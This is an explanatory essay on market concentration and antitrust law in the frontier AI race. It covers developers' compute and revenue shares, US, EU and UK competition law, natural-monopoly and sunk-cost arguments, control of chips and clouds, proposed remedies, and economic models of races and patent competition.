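# Competition, monopoly and antitrust in the AI race

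## The companies, the race and the basics of antitrust law

The AI race is the contest among a small number of companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Antitrust, which lawyers outside the United States call competition law, is the body of law against anticompetitive agreements, exclusionary conduct by dominant firms and harmful mergers. It affects the race in two ways that can conflict. It is the main legal check on a company that wins by shutting out its rivals, and it also restricts the agreements rival developers may make with each other, including ones they might want to make for safety.

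### The developers and their industry

Five companies stand out for their computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, released in September 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are solely AI businesses. The other three are part of much larger companies: Google, Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI.

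Compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI models, is only a rough guide to who is ahead, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also notes. By that article's tentative estimates, OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, while Anthropic had a million or more and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute, but DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's share, and Meta used many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. Together, these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models, but Epoch AI could not establish the size of those efforts.

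Chinese companies are the main challengers from outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. They are much closer technically. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls and charges for access.

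Followers can also learn directly from leaders through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters. An early example is Alpaca, an open model trained on the outputs of closed ones, which Vipra and Korinek (2023) mention in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. If a nearly-as-good model has open weights, customers can download it and switch when the leader raises its price. Distillation lets rivals imitate the leader cheaply, which shortens the time in which the leader has something unique to sell.

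The industry has four layers. The bottom layer is chips, which frontier developers get mainly from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The second is the cloud companies, which fill data centres with chips and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though Meta mostly uses its chips itself. The third layer is the models, and the fourth is the applications that people and businesses use, such as chatbots, coding tools and software for reviewing contracts.

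Few of the companies stay in one layer. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts it in products with very large audiences. OpenAI and Anthropic started in the middle layer, building models on mostly rented compute, and have since expanded into applications. Rivals are therefore often each other's suppliers. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose models compete with Claude, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for compute from xAI, including all of a data centre that xAI had built for itself. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four chokepoints at which a large technology company could squeeze a smaller competitor: computing resources, data, access to models, and the distribution of products. A developer that depends on a competitor for its chips is exposed at the first of these, however good its models are.

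The companies are racing first for money. Business spending on deploying AI reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion the year before, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Frontier developers received 69% of that spending. The commercial race is hard to separate from the technical one because developers use revenue to buy compute, which they use to build better models. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

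The prize could be much larger than a software market. Vipra and Korinek, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, observed that a technology useful for almost every task might leave its makers competing "for the entire economy". Whoever first achieves full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, might also gain an advantage that others cannot close. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the industry had not fully automated that research but that AI was already speeding up its own development, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Governments have a stake too, and Corrigan treats American leadership over China as a reason to care about how the domestic market works.

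### Market share, market power and power concentration

Whether anyone dominates this industry depends on what counts as the market. Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend to build on AI models through a programming interface, compared with 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported a survey of businesses that build AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Of the 162 that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The survey is small, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but both sets of figures could be right because Menlo measured spending while Marshall counted customers. The choice of measure also matters for open models, which account for 19% of usage in Menlo's data but 4% of spending because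 they cost so little to run.

Antitrust lawyers treat market share only as evidence of market power, the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. The Department of Justice's 2008 report *Competition and Monopoly* defines monopoly power as market power that is both substantial and durable. The department withdrew the report in 2009, but the definition comes from court decisions that still apply. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. Lawyers still start from those figures. Anthropic's 55% is below even the doubtful range. Its share may not be durable either, since Google's fell from 21% to 9% in a single year, which suggests that customers can leave a supplier quickly. But Anthropic's own share rose from 40% over the same year, which could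 be a sign that it is gaining market power.

Power concentration, in which a few actors gain lasting control over economic or political outcomes, is a different worry because it can happen without higher prices. A developer could gain such control while cutting its prices every year if governments, banks and hospitals came to depend on its models. It could also keep its strongest model to itself and use it for its own research, trading or lobbying. A court would then struggle to define the market in which the developer was too powerful, because the model would not be for sale.

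Antitrust law deals with market power. Senator John Sherman, whose name is on the first federal antitrust statute, compared the trusts of his day to kings, but modern courts mainly ask what happens to competition and consumers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* explains that no company becomes illegal just by reaching a certain size. Limiting market power can also limit power more broadly, because a company with real competitors usually finds it harder to dictate terms to anybody. But much of what people fear from the AI race is the concentration of power, which antitrust law addresses only indirectly.

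### The statutes and their enforcers

American antitrust law rests on three federal statutes: the Sherman Act (1890), the Clayton Act (1914) and the Federal Trade Commission Act (1914). Congress wrote them in general terms and left the courts to work out most of the specific rules.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that this covers only unreasonable restraints, although the words taken literally would cover almost any business deal. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate it, even if its competitors welcome the decision.

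Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements without hearing any justification. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists fixing prices, dividing markets and rigging bids as the plain cases. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football television rights, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily also condemn agreements between competitors to limit output under this rule, because they are so likely to do harm.

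Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. If it succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also benefits competition, such as through a better product or lower costs. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. Defendants usually win these cases, which require economists and documentary evidence and often take years.

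Two AI developers that agreed on a minimum price for access to their models would have no defence. If the same two agreed on a common format for reporting security flaws, a court would apply the rule of reason and very probably let them go ahead. Harder cases turn on which test applies, and the label does not always settle it. The college football agreement did limit output, yet the Court used the rule of reason, on the ground that sports teams cannot offer a competition at all without agreeing on some things. (The colleges lost anyway.)

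Section 2 of the Sherman Act deals with single companies and prohibits them from monopolising a market or attempting to. To prove monopolisation, a plaintiff has to show that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it won or kept that power through exclusionary conduct rather than a better product, business skill or luck. According to the FTC's guide, having a monopoly is legal, and so is charging high prices. A frontier developer that took the whole market because its models were the best would not violate section 2, but it might if it did so by, for example, making a cloud company refuse to serve its rivals.

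Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly", so the government can act before any harm has happened. Companies planning a large deal must notify the government and wait. If officials want to investigate further, they issue a "second request" for documents and data, and under FTC procedure the companies may not close the deal until they have complied and a further waiting period has ended.

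Several kinds of plaintiff can enforce these laws, which matters a great deal for AI developers that want to cooperate. The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department and the FTC share federal enforcement. Only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes, which in practice means clear cases such as price fixing. A company can be fined up to $100 million, sometimes more, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The FTC enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and reaches somewhat further than the Sherman Act. State attorneys general can sue under federal law or their own states' antitrust laws. Private parties bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC, and can collect triple damages. An informal assurance from federal officials therefore protects developers less than it might seem to. Felstead points out that a federal decision not to prosecute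 does not bind state attorneys general. It also does not prevent a competitor or customer from suing for triple damages.

The European Union and the United Kingdom divide the subject in much the same way. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements, and Article 102 covers abuse of dominance, which Brennan (2008) notes is the usual term outside America for single-firm offences. A separate regulation covers mergers. The UK's Competition Act 1998 copies the two articles almost word for word, and its Enterprise Act 2002 covers mergers. The main enforcers are the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, and either can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. European law differs from American law in two important ways. A dominant company can break the law simply by charging unfair prices, and Article 101 contains a written exception for agreements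 that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Private plaintiffs can sue in both the EU and the UK, but not for triple damages. The legal news service JD Supra reported that in July 2024 the American, EU and British authorities jointly promised to protect competition in generative AI, each under its own laws.

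### What the dispute is about

People who accept all of this still disagree about where the race is heading. Some expect a monopoly or near-monopoly, because training a frontier model costs so much or the leader will extend its lead. Others see imitators, open-weight models and customers who switch, and expect AI markets to stay competitive. Many safety researchers and some developers think the competition itself is the danger, since a company that stops to test its models properly may fall behind. Five questions underlie the disagreement: whether a lead in AI lasts, how far antitrust law reaches, whether rival developers may lawfully agree to slow down, whether safety rules protect the leading companies, and which legal routes might let developers cooperate on safety while still competing.

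## The view that AI's costs favour a single supplier

The main argument for expecting monopoly in AI is that a frontier model costs a great deal to train and much less to run. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that this pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Their 2024 paper *Concentrating Intelligence*, published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025, revised the argument after a year in which many rivals had caught up with the leader. Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, reach a similar view from the law of regulated industries such as railways and telephone networks. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) applied the idea to machine learning before ChatGPT existed. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania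 and Sitaraman, 2024) extended the analysis to the chips and data centres that models run on.

### One firm's costs against two

Economists define natural monopoly by cost. Write C(q) for the cost of producing q units of something. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the output between them,

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2).

Economists call this property subadditivity. The formula does not include the number of firms actually in the market, so an industry with five suppliers can still be a natural monopoly, but with higher total costs than necessary.

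Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion, serving customers costs $1 per unit of use, and customers want 4 billion units. A single firm spends $2 billion on training and $4 billion on serving, an average of $1.50 a unit. If two firms split the market equally, each spends $2 billion on training and $2 billion on serving, an average of $2.00 a unit. The extra $0.50 a unit covers the second training run. Google seems to have reasoned similarly when it merged its two AI divisions, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. According to Vipra and Korinek, it did so mainly to avoid duplicate work.

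Price competition can drive one of the two firms out, which a cost advantage alone does not. If customers regard the two models as interchangeable, either firm can take the other's business by charging slightly less, and undercutting is profitable until the price falls to $1, the cost of serving one more unit. At that price both firms cover their serving costs but recover none of what they spent on training. One of them has to leave, merge or make its product different, and an outsider who foresees the price war won't enter. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market of November 2024 was close to it, since many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They also suggested that the rising cost of staying in the race helped to explain why larger firms absorbed three smaller developers that year. Microsoft absorbed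 Inflection AI, Amazon absorbed Adept and Google absorbed Character.ai, all through hiring and licensing deals rather than formal mergers.

The picture changes if the market grows:

| Demand | Training cost per firm | Average cost with one firm | Average cost with two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion units | $2 billion | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| 40 billion units | $2 billion | $1.05 | $1.10 |
| 40 billion units | $20 billion | $1.50 | $2.00 |

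In the middle row, a single supplier still saves exactly one training run, so the market still meets the definition of a natural monopoly. But the saving is only five cents a unit, and a monopolist could easily add more than that to its price, so customers would do better to pay two competing firms $1.10. The formula alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a natural monopoly needs regulating. McNish (2026), writing in the *Vermont Law Review*, complains that theorists turned natural monopoly into "a unicorn", something they could describe but never find, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate one.

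### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

In the bottom row, training costs have grown as fast as demand, and the advantage of a single supplier has returned to its original level. Much of the dispute is over which of the two lower rows better describes AI.

The economist John Sutton offered a general reason why a growing market may not support more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he distinguished two kinds of cost that a firm cannot recover if it fails. Technology determines exogenous costs. A salt producer, for example, needs a plant of a certain size, and as the population grows there is room for more plants and more producers. Firms choose their endogenous costs, such as spending on advertising or research to make customers prefer their product. A bigger market makes those customers worth more, so each firm spends more, and any firm that doesn't will lose customers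 to those that do. The extra spending uses up the revenue that could have supported more firms.

Sutton tested this theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Among industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, concentration could be much lower in larger markets. But a few firms kept large shares in industries that advertised heavily, such as breakfast cereals and soup, however big the market became. He later extended the theory to industries that spend heavily on research.

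Frontier AI seems to belong to Sutton's second group. The technology would allow a developer to spend $2 billion on a model, but it chooses to spend $20 billion because it expects a better model and because its rivals are making the same calculation. That expectation comes from scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the compute used to train it. Korinek and Vipra similarly write that as training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, but the market is growing too, and they could not say which would grow faster. If each unit in the example earned 50 cents more than it cost to serve, 4 billion units would pay for one $2 billion training run, and 40 billion would pay for ten such runs or one $20 billion run.

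According to the figures available to Korinek and Vipra, the compute in frontier models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year for 15 years, and spending on it by a factor of about 3.1 a year. Extrapolating these rates pointed to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. They were wary of this extrapolation because no industry can outgrow the whole economy for ever, although AI might also make the economy grow faster.

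Even the training cost was uncertain. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft of the paper, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Google had spent $650 million training its Gemini model. The November 2024 draft cited an Epoch AI figure of $130 million for the compute behind Gemini Ultra, the largest version. In the worked example, an error of that size in the training cost would turn a strong case for a single supplier into a weak one.

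Sutton's theory also doesn't predict a monopoly. It sets a minimum level of concentration, so it predicts a few large firms but not whether there will be one or five. Raising spending is also profitable only if enough customers will switch to a better product. If most of them are happy with a cheap model, a developer gains little by outspending its rivals. Vipra and Korinek allowed for this in 2023, when they expected concentration among the most capable models and intense competition among the rest. Some legal scholars go further and argue that a follower can match a frontier model cheaply by waiting about six months, in which case the huge spending on training gives a developer only a short lead.

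Developments between the two papers do not fit the theory well. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and at the end of that year OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together took 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users compare two models' answers without a fixed marking scheme. The top-ranked model would have beaten the second-ranked one only about 55% of the time. Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra softened their wording accordingly, writing in the later paper that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards concentration.

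AI's cost structure had not changed as competitors entered the market, however, and those who expected a single supplier had an explanation for the new entrants. Many digital platform markets also started with one leader, followed by a rush of entrants and years of losses, until the money ran out and one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The entrants had joined in the hope of being among the survivors. If AI is following the same course, we should expect many competitors shortly before a monopoly. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to test as long as investors are willing to cover the losses.

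### Scope, data and scarce inputs

Developers also benefit from economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than several specialists can. Suppose that lawyers and doctors each need an AI system. At the example's price of $2 billion per model, two specialists that each trained one from scratch would spend $4 billion in total. A general developer could train one model and adapt it twice, at perhaps $50 million each time, for a total of $2.1 billion. (The $50 million is illustrative, but Vipra and Korinek report that adapting a model costs far less than training one.) A specialist would need some other advantage to survive, and that advantage is often data. A hospital, for example, already owns the patient records that would make a general model useful to it, and Vipra and Korinek doubt that developers could easily replace such customers.

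Economies of scope also make a monopoly more worrying, because a company that controlled the only good general model would have power over law, medicine, software and every other business that relied on it. Narechania and Sitaraman expect that in many fields only one or a few foundation models (general models that other companies adapt to their own uses) will survive for each broad type of task, such as producing text or images.

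Narechania's 2022 article put more weight on data from users. The first product on the market attracts customers, and their questions and corrections become training data that no competitor has. The developer uses the data to improve the product, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. On this account, a small early lead could become "insurmountable".

Korinek and Vipra are more doubtful. They say that users generate useful data, but that it isn't the main source of improvement in language models. Chatbots also lack the network effects of a telephone system or a social network, since ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to one person when another joins. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed in 2024 that learning from users can even favour the firm that is behind. If the first million corrections teach a model a lot and the tenth million teach it very little, the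 follower gains more than the leader from each new customer. The feedback argument looks stronger for specialised products. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of software for diagnosing cancer, where a company with exclusive access to the right medical data might face no serious competitor and so have little reason to make its diagnoses more accurate. For general chatbots, habit may protect the leader more than data does, because people tend to stay with the one they already know.

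Latecomers also have to pay more for training data. Early developers collected training text from the web at little cost, but by 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software, and other sites had begun to charge. Developers can have existing models write new training text, but that increases their need for compute.

Experienced researchers are scarce too. They prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and where other good researchers already work, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. The leader avoids this extra pay, and the researchers it hires lower its costs further by finding ways to train a model with less compute.

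These shortages are barriers to entry, which are easy to confuse with natural monopoly. A shortage of engineers protects the companies that already employ them, however many there are, but it doesn't make one supplier cheaper than two. The rise of xAI also suggests that a newcomer can overcome the barriers. Korinek and Vipra took it as evidence that the frontier was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". That makes monopoly somewhat less of a concern, but few people can spend that much.

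### Control of chips and clouds

A monopoly in AI could also begin outside the market for models, in chips or cloud computing. In a 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania warned that critical layers of the industry were already highly concentrated, and their longer 2024 article set out the evidence. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and charged up to $200 million for each machine. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, dominated chip production. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chips known as GPUs ranged from 80% to 95%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the cloud market. Cloud providers charged customers to move their data out, which made it hard to leave, and some businesses said that even a 20% discount elsewhere wouldn't persuade them to switch. These figures date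 from 2023 or before, and the cloud companies now use many more of their own chips.

A company that controls chips or data centres and also sells models can charge a dependent rival more, make that rival wait during a shortage, or build its own model into office software that customers already use. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra observed that once Microsoft began to develop competing models, it could use that position "to strangle OpenAI".

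This argument holds even if models aren't a natural monopoly. Several developers might cover their training costs and still lose out because a competitor owns the data centres. Narechania and Sitaraman don't expect open models to solve the problem, because someone who downloads a model for free still has to rent chips to run it at scale. The model's owner can also attach conditions, as Meta did when it required companies with more than 700 million users to ask permission before using its Llama models. And a large company can profit from free software that others developed. In 2019 Amazon launched a paid database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database, in competition with MongoDB's own developers.

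Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* restated the antimonopoly case after DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, had matched or beaten the American leaders "with a fraction of the resources". DeepSeek's success weakens the claim that training costs will leave only one developer. It does much less to weaken the argument about chips and cloud computing, since cheap models still need hardware to run on.

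Owning several layers can also benefit customers. When a chip company and a model developer are separate, each adds its own profit margin, and the customer pays both. A company that does both has a reason to charge less in total, because a high internal price for chips would reduce sales of its models. It can also design the chips and the models to work together. Korinek and Vipra accept these benefits and consider integration harmful when it shuts rivals out. Integrated companies do not always shut rivals out. Google and xAI both sell compute to Anthropic, apparently because they value the rent more than the damage they could do to a rival by refusing.

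### The remedies

If one supplier is cheaper than two, a government that simply tried to increase the number of developers would be paying for extra training runs. Most of the remedies proposed by people who hold this view are therefore meant to keep the savings of large scale while limiting how the large company can use its position.

Vipra and Korinek start with contestability, which means that outsiders can enter a market easily enough that even a lone supplier has to keep its prices down. They want regulators to stop incumbents from adding artificial obstacles to the natural ones, not to decide how many developers there should be. Such obstacles include buying promising startups, signing exclusive deals with cloud companies and selling below cost until competitors give up. They would also ban clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, and have regulators regularly collect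 information about developers' costs. Without that information, it is very hard to prove that a low price was meant to drive competitors out.

Contestability, however, depends on how much an entrant loses if it fails. A trained model that nobody wants is worth almost nothing. Chips and data centres keep more of their value (xAI, for example, rented a whole data centre to Anthropic), so entry may be less risky than the total spending suggests. It is still far from the textbook case, in which an entrant can leave and recover its money.

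If competition remains too weak, Vipra and Korinek would regulate the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies. The worked example shows why setting the price is difficult. Each additional unit costs $1 to serve, but a price cap of $1 would leave the developer with a $2 billion loss. A cap of $1.50 would cover the existing model but leave nothing for a more expensive successor. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that regulators may not know a developer's true costs, that a generous cap encourages wasteful investment, and that political pressure for a low cap can discourage investment or reduce quality. They would also set quality standards, including for reliability, privacy and safety. They suggest that developers might have to spend on safety research in proportion to the risks, much as banks must hold capital against possible losses.

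Rules on equal treatment require less of a regulator. Under American utility law, similar customers who receive a similar service must pay the same price. A comparable rule for AI could stop a developer from favouring its own applications over those of companies that build on its model. It might also have affected the launch of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered early to a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, giving them a head start over their competitors. Both pairs of authors also favour interoperability, meaning common technical standards that let a business replace one model with another without rebuilding its software.

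Another remedy is to separate the layers of the industry. Separating models from clouds would avoid the duplicated training cost that would return if a model developer were split into two competitors. Vipra and Korinek treat break-ups as a last resort and compare them to the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T. One version would prevent investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or in businesses such as search. Narechania and Sitaraman favour separation more strongly. They argue that the internet flourished partly because regulators had kept the companies that carried data from controlling the services that used it. In AI, such a rule would affect Google most, and customers would lose any benefits of having one company work in every layer.

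Narechania and Sitaraman also propose public options, which are publicly provided services that people can use instead of private ones. *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, similarly recommends government-funded compute and research. In the example, a public model would add $2 billion in training costs. With demand of 4 billion units, that would be worth paying if the public model brought the private price down by more than 50 cents per unit. With ten times the demand, a fall of five cents would be enough, as long as training costs stayed the same. If they also rose tenfold, the government would have to join the escalation that Sutton described or offer a model that was falling behind. Public compute would avoid part of this problem, because several developers could share it. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, in which the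 users of a service own the company that provides it.

Narechania and Sitaraman want these rules in place before any abuse occurs, because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. The usual objection, that AI changes too fast to regulate in advance, has some force against price controls. By Korinek and Vipra's figures, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, so a cap based on one year's costs could be far too high by the next. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the layers of the industry, and the companies that control them, change much more slowly than the products do. This reply supports separation and equal-access rules better than it supports price controls, because a regulator can enforce those rules without knowing what a unit of AI costs to produce.

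## The view that the leader of a race pulls away

Monopoly can also emerge even where two firms could supply a market as cheaply as one. If companies keep competing for the same money and customers, bad luck will eventually drive some out, and those that leave may not return. A leader may also have stronger reasons than its followers to spend on research or, in AI, on better research tools. Some writers also argue that a big enough lead would bring political power.

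### A fair game with one survivor

Suppose two players hold 60 and 40 units of money. In each round they toss a fair coin and the loser pays the winner one unit, until one of them has nothing left. Neither has an advantage in any round, yet one player always ends up with all 100 units, because a long enough winning streak would end the game from any position, and such a streak eventually comes.

The larger player wins 60% of the time. The coin is fair, so a player's average holding over many repetitions of the game never changes. The larger player starts with 60 units and finishes with either 100 or none, and the average can stay at 60 only if it finishes with 100 in 60% of games. To find how long the game lasts, write D(x) for the average number of rounds remaining when one player has x units. Each toss takes one round and moves x up or down by one, so

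D(x) = 1 + ½D(x + 1) + ½D(x − 1), with D(0) = D(100) = 0.

The solution is D(x) = x(100 − x), which gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 rounds.

If each round stands for a new generation of AI models and there are two generations a year, the game lasts 1,200 years. But if the players stake ten units at a time, it takes 24 rounds on average, or 12 years, and the larger player's chance of winning is still 60%. Luck therefore removes competitors quickly only when they risk a large part of what they have in each round. A developer that borrows heavily to train one model takes roughly this kind of risk.

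A slight edge in each round matters more than a head start. With stakes of one unit, a larger player with a 51% chance of winning each round wins the game 93% of the time. If the smaller player has the 51% chance instead, it wins the game 81% of the time, despite starting with only 40 units.

A losing company might try to survive by betting less. In the yard-sale model, which physicists use to study the distribution of wealth, the stake is always a fraction of the poorer player's holding, so it shrinks as that player loses. If the fraction is 10%, a player with 40 units who loses a round has 36, and winning the next round brings back only 3.6, for a total of 39.6. Winning first and then losing also leaves 39.6. The poorer player therefore loses ground even when it wins as often as it loses. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that the richer player can also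 endure longer runs of losses. Bruce Boghosian and colleagues proved that a single player eventually holds all the wealth, a result that *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) takes as its starting point.

However, nobody new can join either game, and losers can recover only by winning. New entrants would bring in money and keep the game going. Followers that can copy the winner get back part of what they lost. Differences between products also protect the losers. A company with the best coding tool can lose its chatbot customers and keep the programmers who use that tool, so it never risks its whole business at once.

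*Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) shows how strong such forces have to be. Its model adds a tax that redistributes wealth and a bonus that favours the richer player in each exchange. Without the bonus, any redistribution, however small, prevents one player from taking everything, but when the bonus is larger than the redistribution, a tiny fraction of the players again holds a large share of the wealth. The comparable question for AI is whether leading helps a developer more than imitation helps its followers.

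### Who spends more on research

Leaders and followers often have different reasons to spend on research. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist with an inventor in a competitive industry. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 and a new technology would earn 150 for whoever controlled it. The monopolist would gain only 50 by inventing it, because the new profit would replace the old, while an outsider would gain the full 150. Economists call this the replacement effect. On its own, it suggests that newcomers will out-invent established monopolists.

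But Arrow's monopolist does not have to worry that someone else will make the invention first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in a 1982 model, which *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the field, explains. A monopolist and an outsider compete for a patent that would let the outsider into the market, and whichever spends more on research gets it. Suppose the monopoly earns 100 and each firm would earn 35 if the outsider entered. The outsider will pay up to 35 for the patent, and the monopolist will pay up to 65, the profit it would lose if the outsider entered. The monopolist will pay more because competition would cut the industry's total profit from 100 to 70. It can therefore win by spending slightly more than 35, and it may then leave the new technology unused.

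This result depends on there being only one way into the market. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, considered a case with several patents, any one of which would let the outsider in. The monopolist then has to win all of them to keep the outsider out. At 35 each, two patents would cost 70, more than the 65 it gains by doing so. If there are several established companies, each would also prefer that another paid to keep newcomers out. No single patent controls entry to frontier AI, and several companies are already there, so Gilbert and Newbery's model seems to describe competition for new techniques poorly. It describes competition for scarce inputs better. A leader that rented chips or hired researchers partly to keep them from a rival would have the same motive as the monopolist in the model.

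Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that an outsider could sell its patent to the monopolist. If so, the patent is worth the same to both, and whichever is better at research will win it. Vickers thought this exception would rarely matter, partly because antitrust authorities were unlikely to allow a sale that preserved a monopoly.

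Jennifer Reinganum raised a more damaging objection in 1983. Extra spending on research makes an early discovery more likely but does not guarantee it. A monopolist that speeds up the discovery also shortens the time it can profit from its existing product, while an outsider has no such profit to lose. Reinganum showed that if the new technology makes the old one obsolete, the monopolist spends less than the outsider and is less likely to win. Gilbert notes that the opposite can happen when the old technology remains a close substitute. In some numerical examples, the monopolist then invests at more than twice the outsider's rate.

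The leader's incentive therefore depends on how completely each generation of models replaces the last. Google's rapid loss of share in business spending suggests that customers soon abandon a weaker model, which makes AI look more like Reinganum's case. No frontier developer has a monopoly to protect, and Arrow treated a temporary monopoly as closer to competition if new firms could still enter with their own inventions.

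### Small leads and leapfrogging

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, each firm makes one decision, but firms in a real race can watch each other and drop out. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) when a tiny head start would make a rival give up.

Suppose an invention is worth enough to repay one firm's research, but two firms would both expect to lose money if they carried on until one succeeded. Firm A starts a day before firm B. Each firm's chance of success grows with its experience, and neither can speed up, so A is always slightly ahead. If both continue, A will be the first to reach the point where it expects to break even by staying to the end. B would still expect a loss at that point and would have to leave. Both firms can work this out in advance, so B leaves at once to save its money, even though its chance of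 making the discovery is almost as good as A's.

B stays in the race if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. It has one when research goes through stages, because B might be lucky in the first stage and start the second one ahead. It also has one when A learns about B's work only after a delay, because B can overtake A before A responds. In the model, shortening that delay makes a tiny lead enough again to drive B out.

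Both kinds of hope exist in AI. Developers keep much of their research secret until they release a model, and a developer that is behind in compute may be the first to find a better training method. The market may also be large enough to repay two or more developers, in which case none of them would have a reason to leave the race. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that the market is too small to repay more than one firm.

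Later models gave less extreme results. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), progress is certain and the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) allowed for luck and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a race with two stages. In both of these 1987 models, the leader's extra effort tends to widen its lead.

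Leaders can also ease off. In Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations, which Gilbert describes, a company's past research keeps improving its chances of a discovery, so a leader with a large stock of knowledge can cut its spending and wait while the follower works harder to catch up. If each addition to that stock helps less than the one before, the follower always spends more than the leader. If each addition helps more, the leader has a reason to keep building its stock, though the follower still tries to catch up once it has learned enough.

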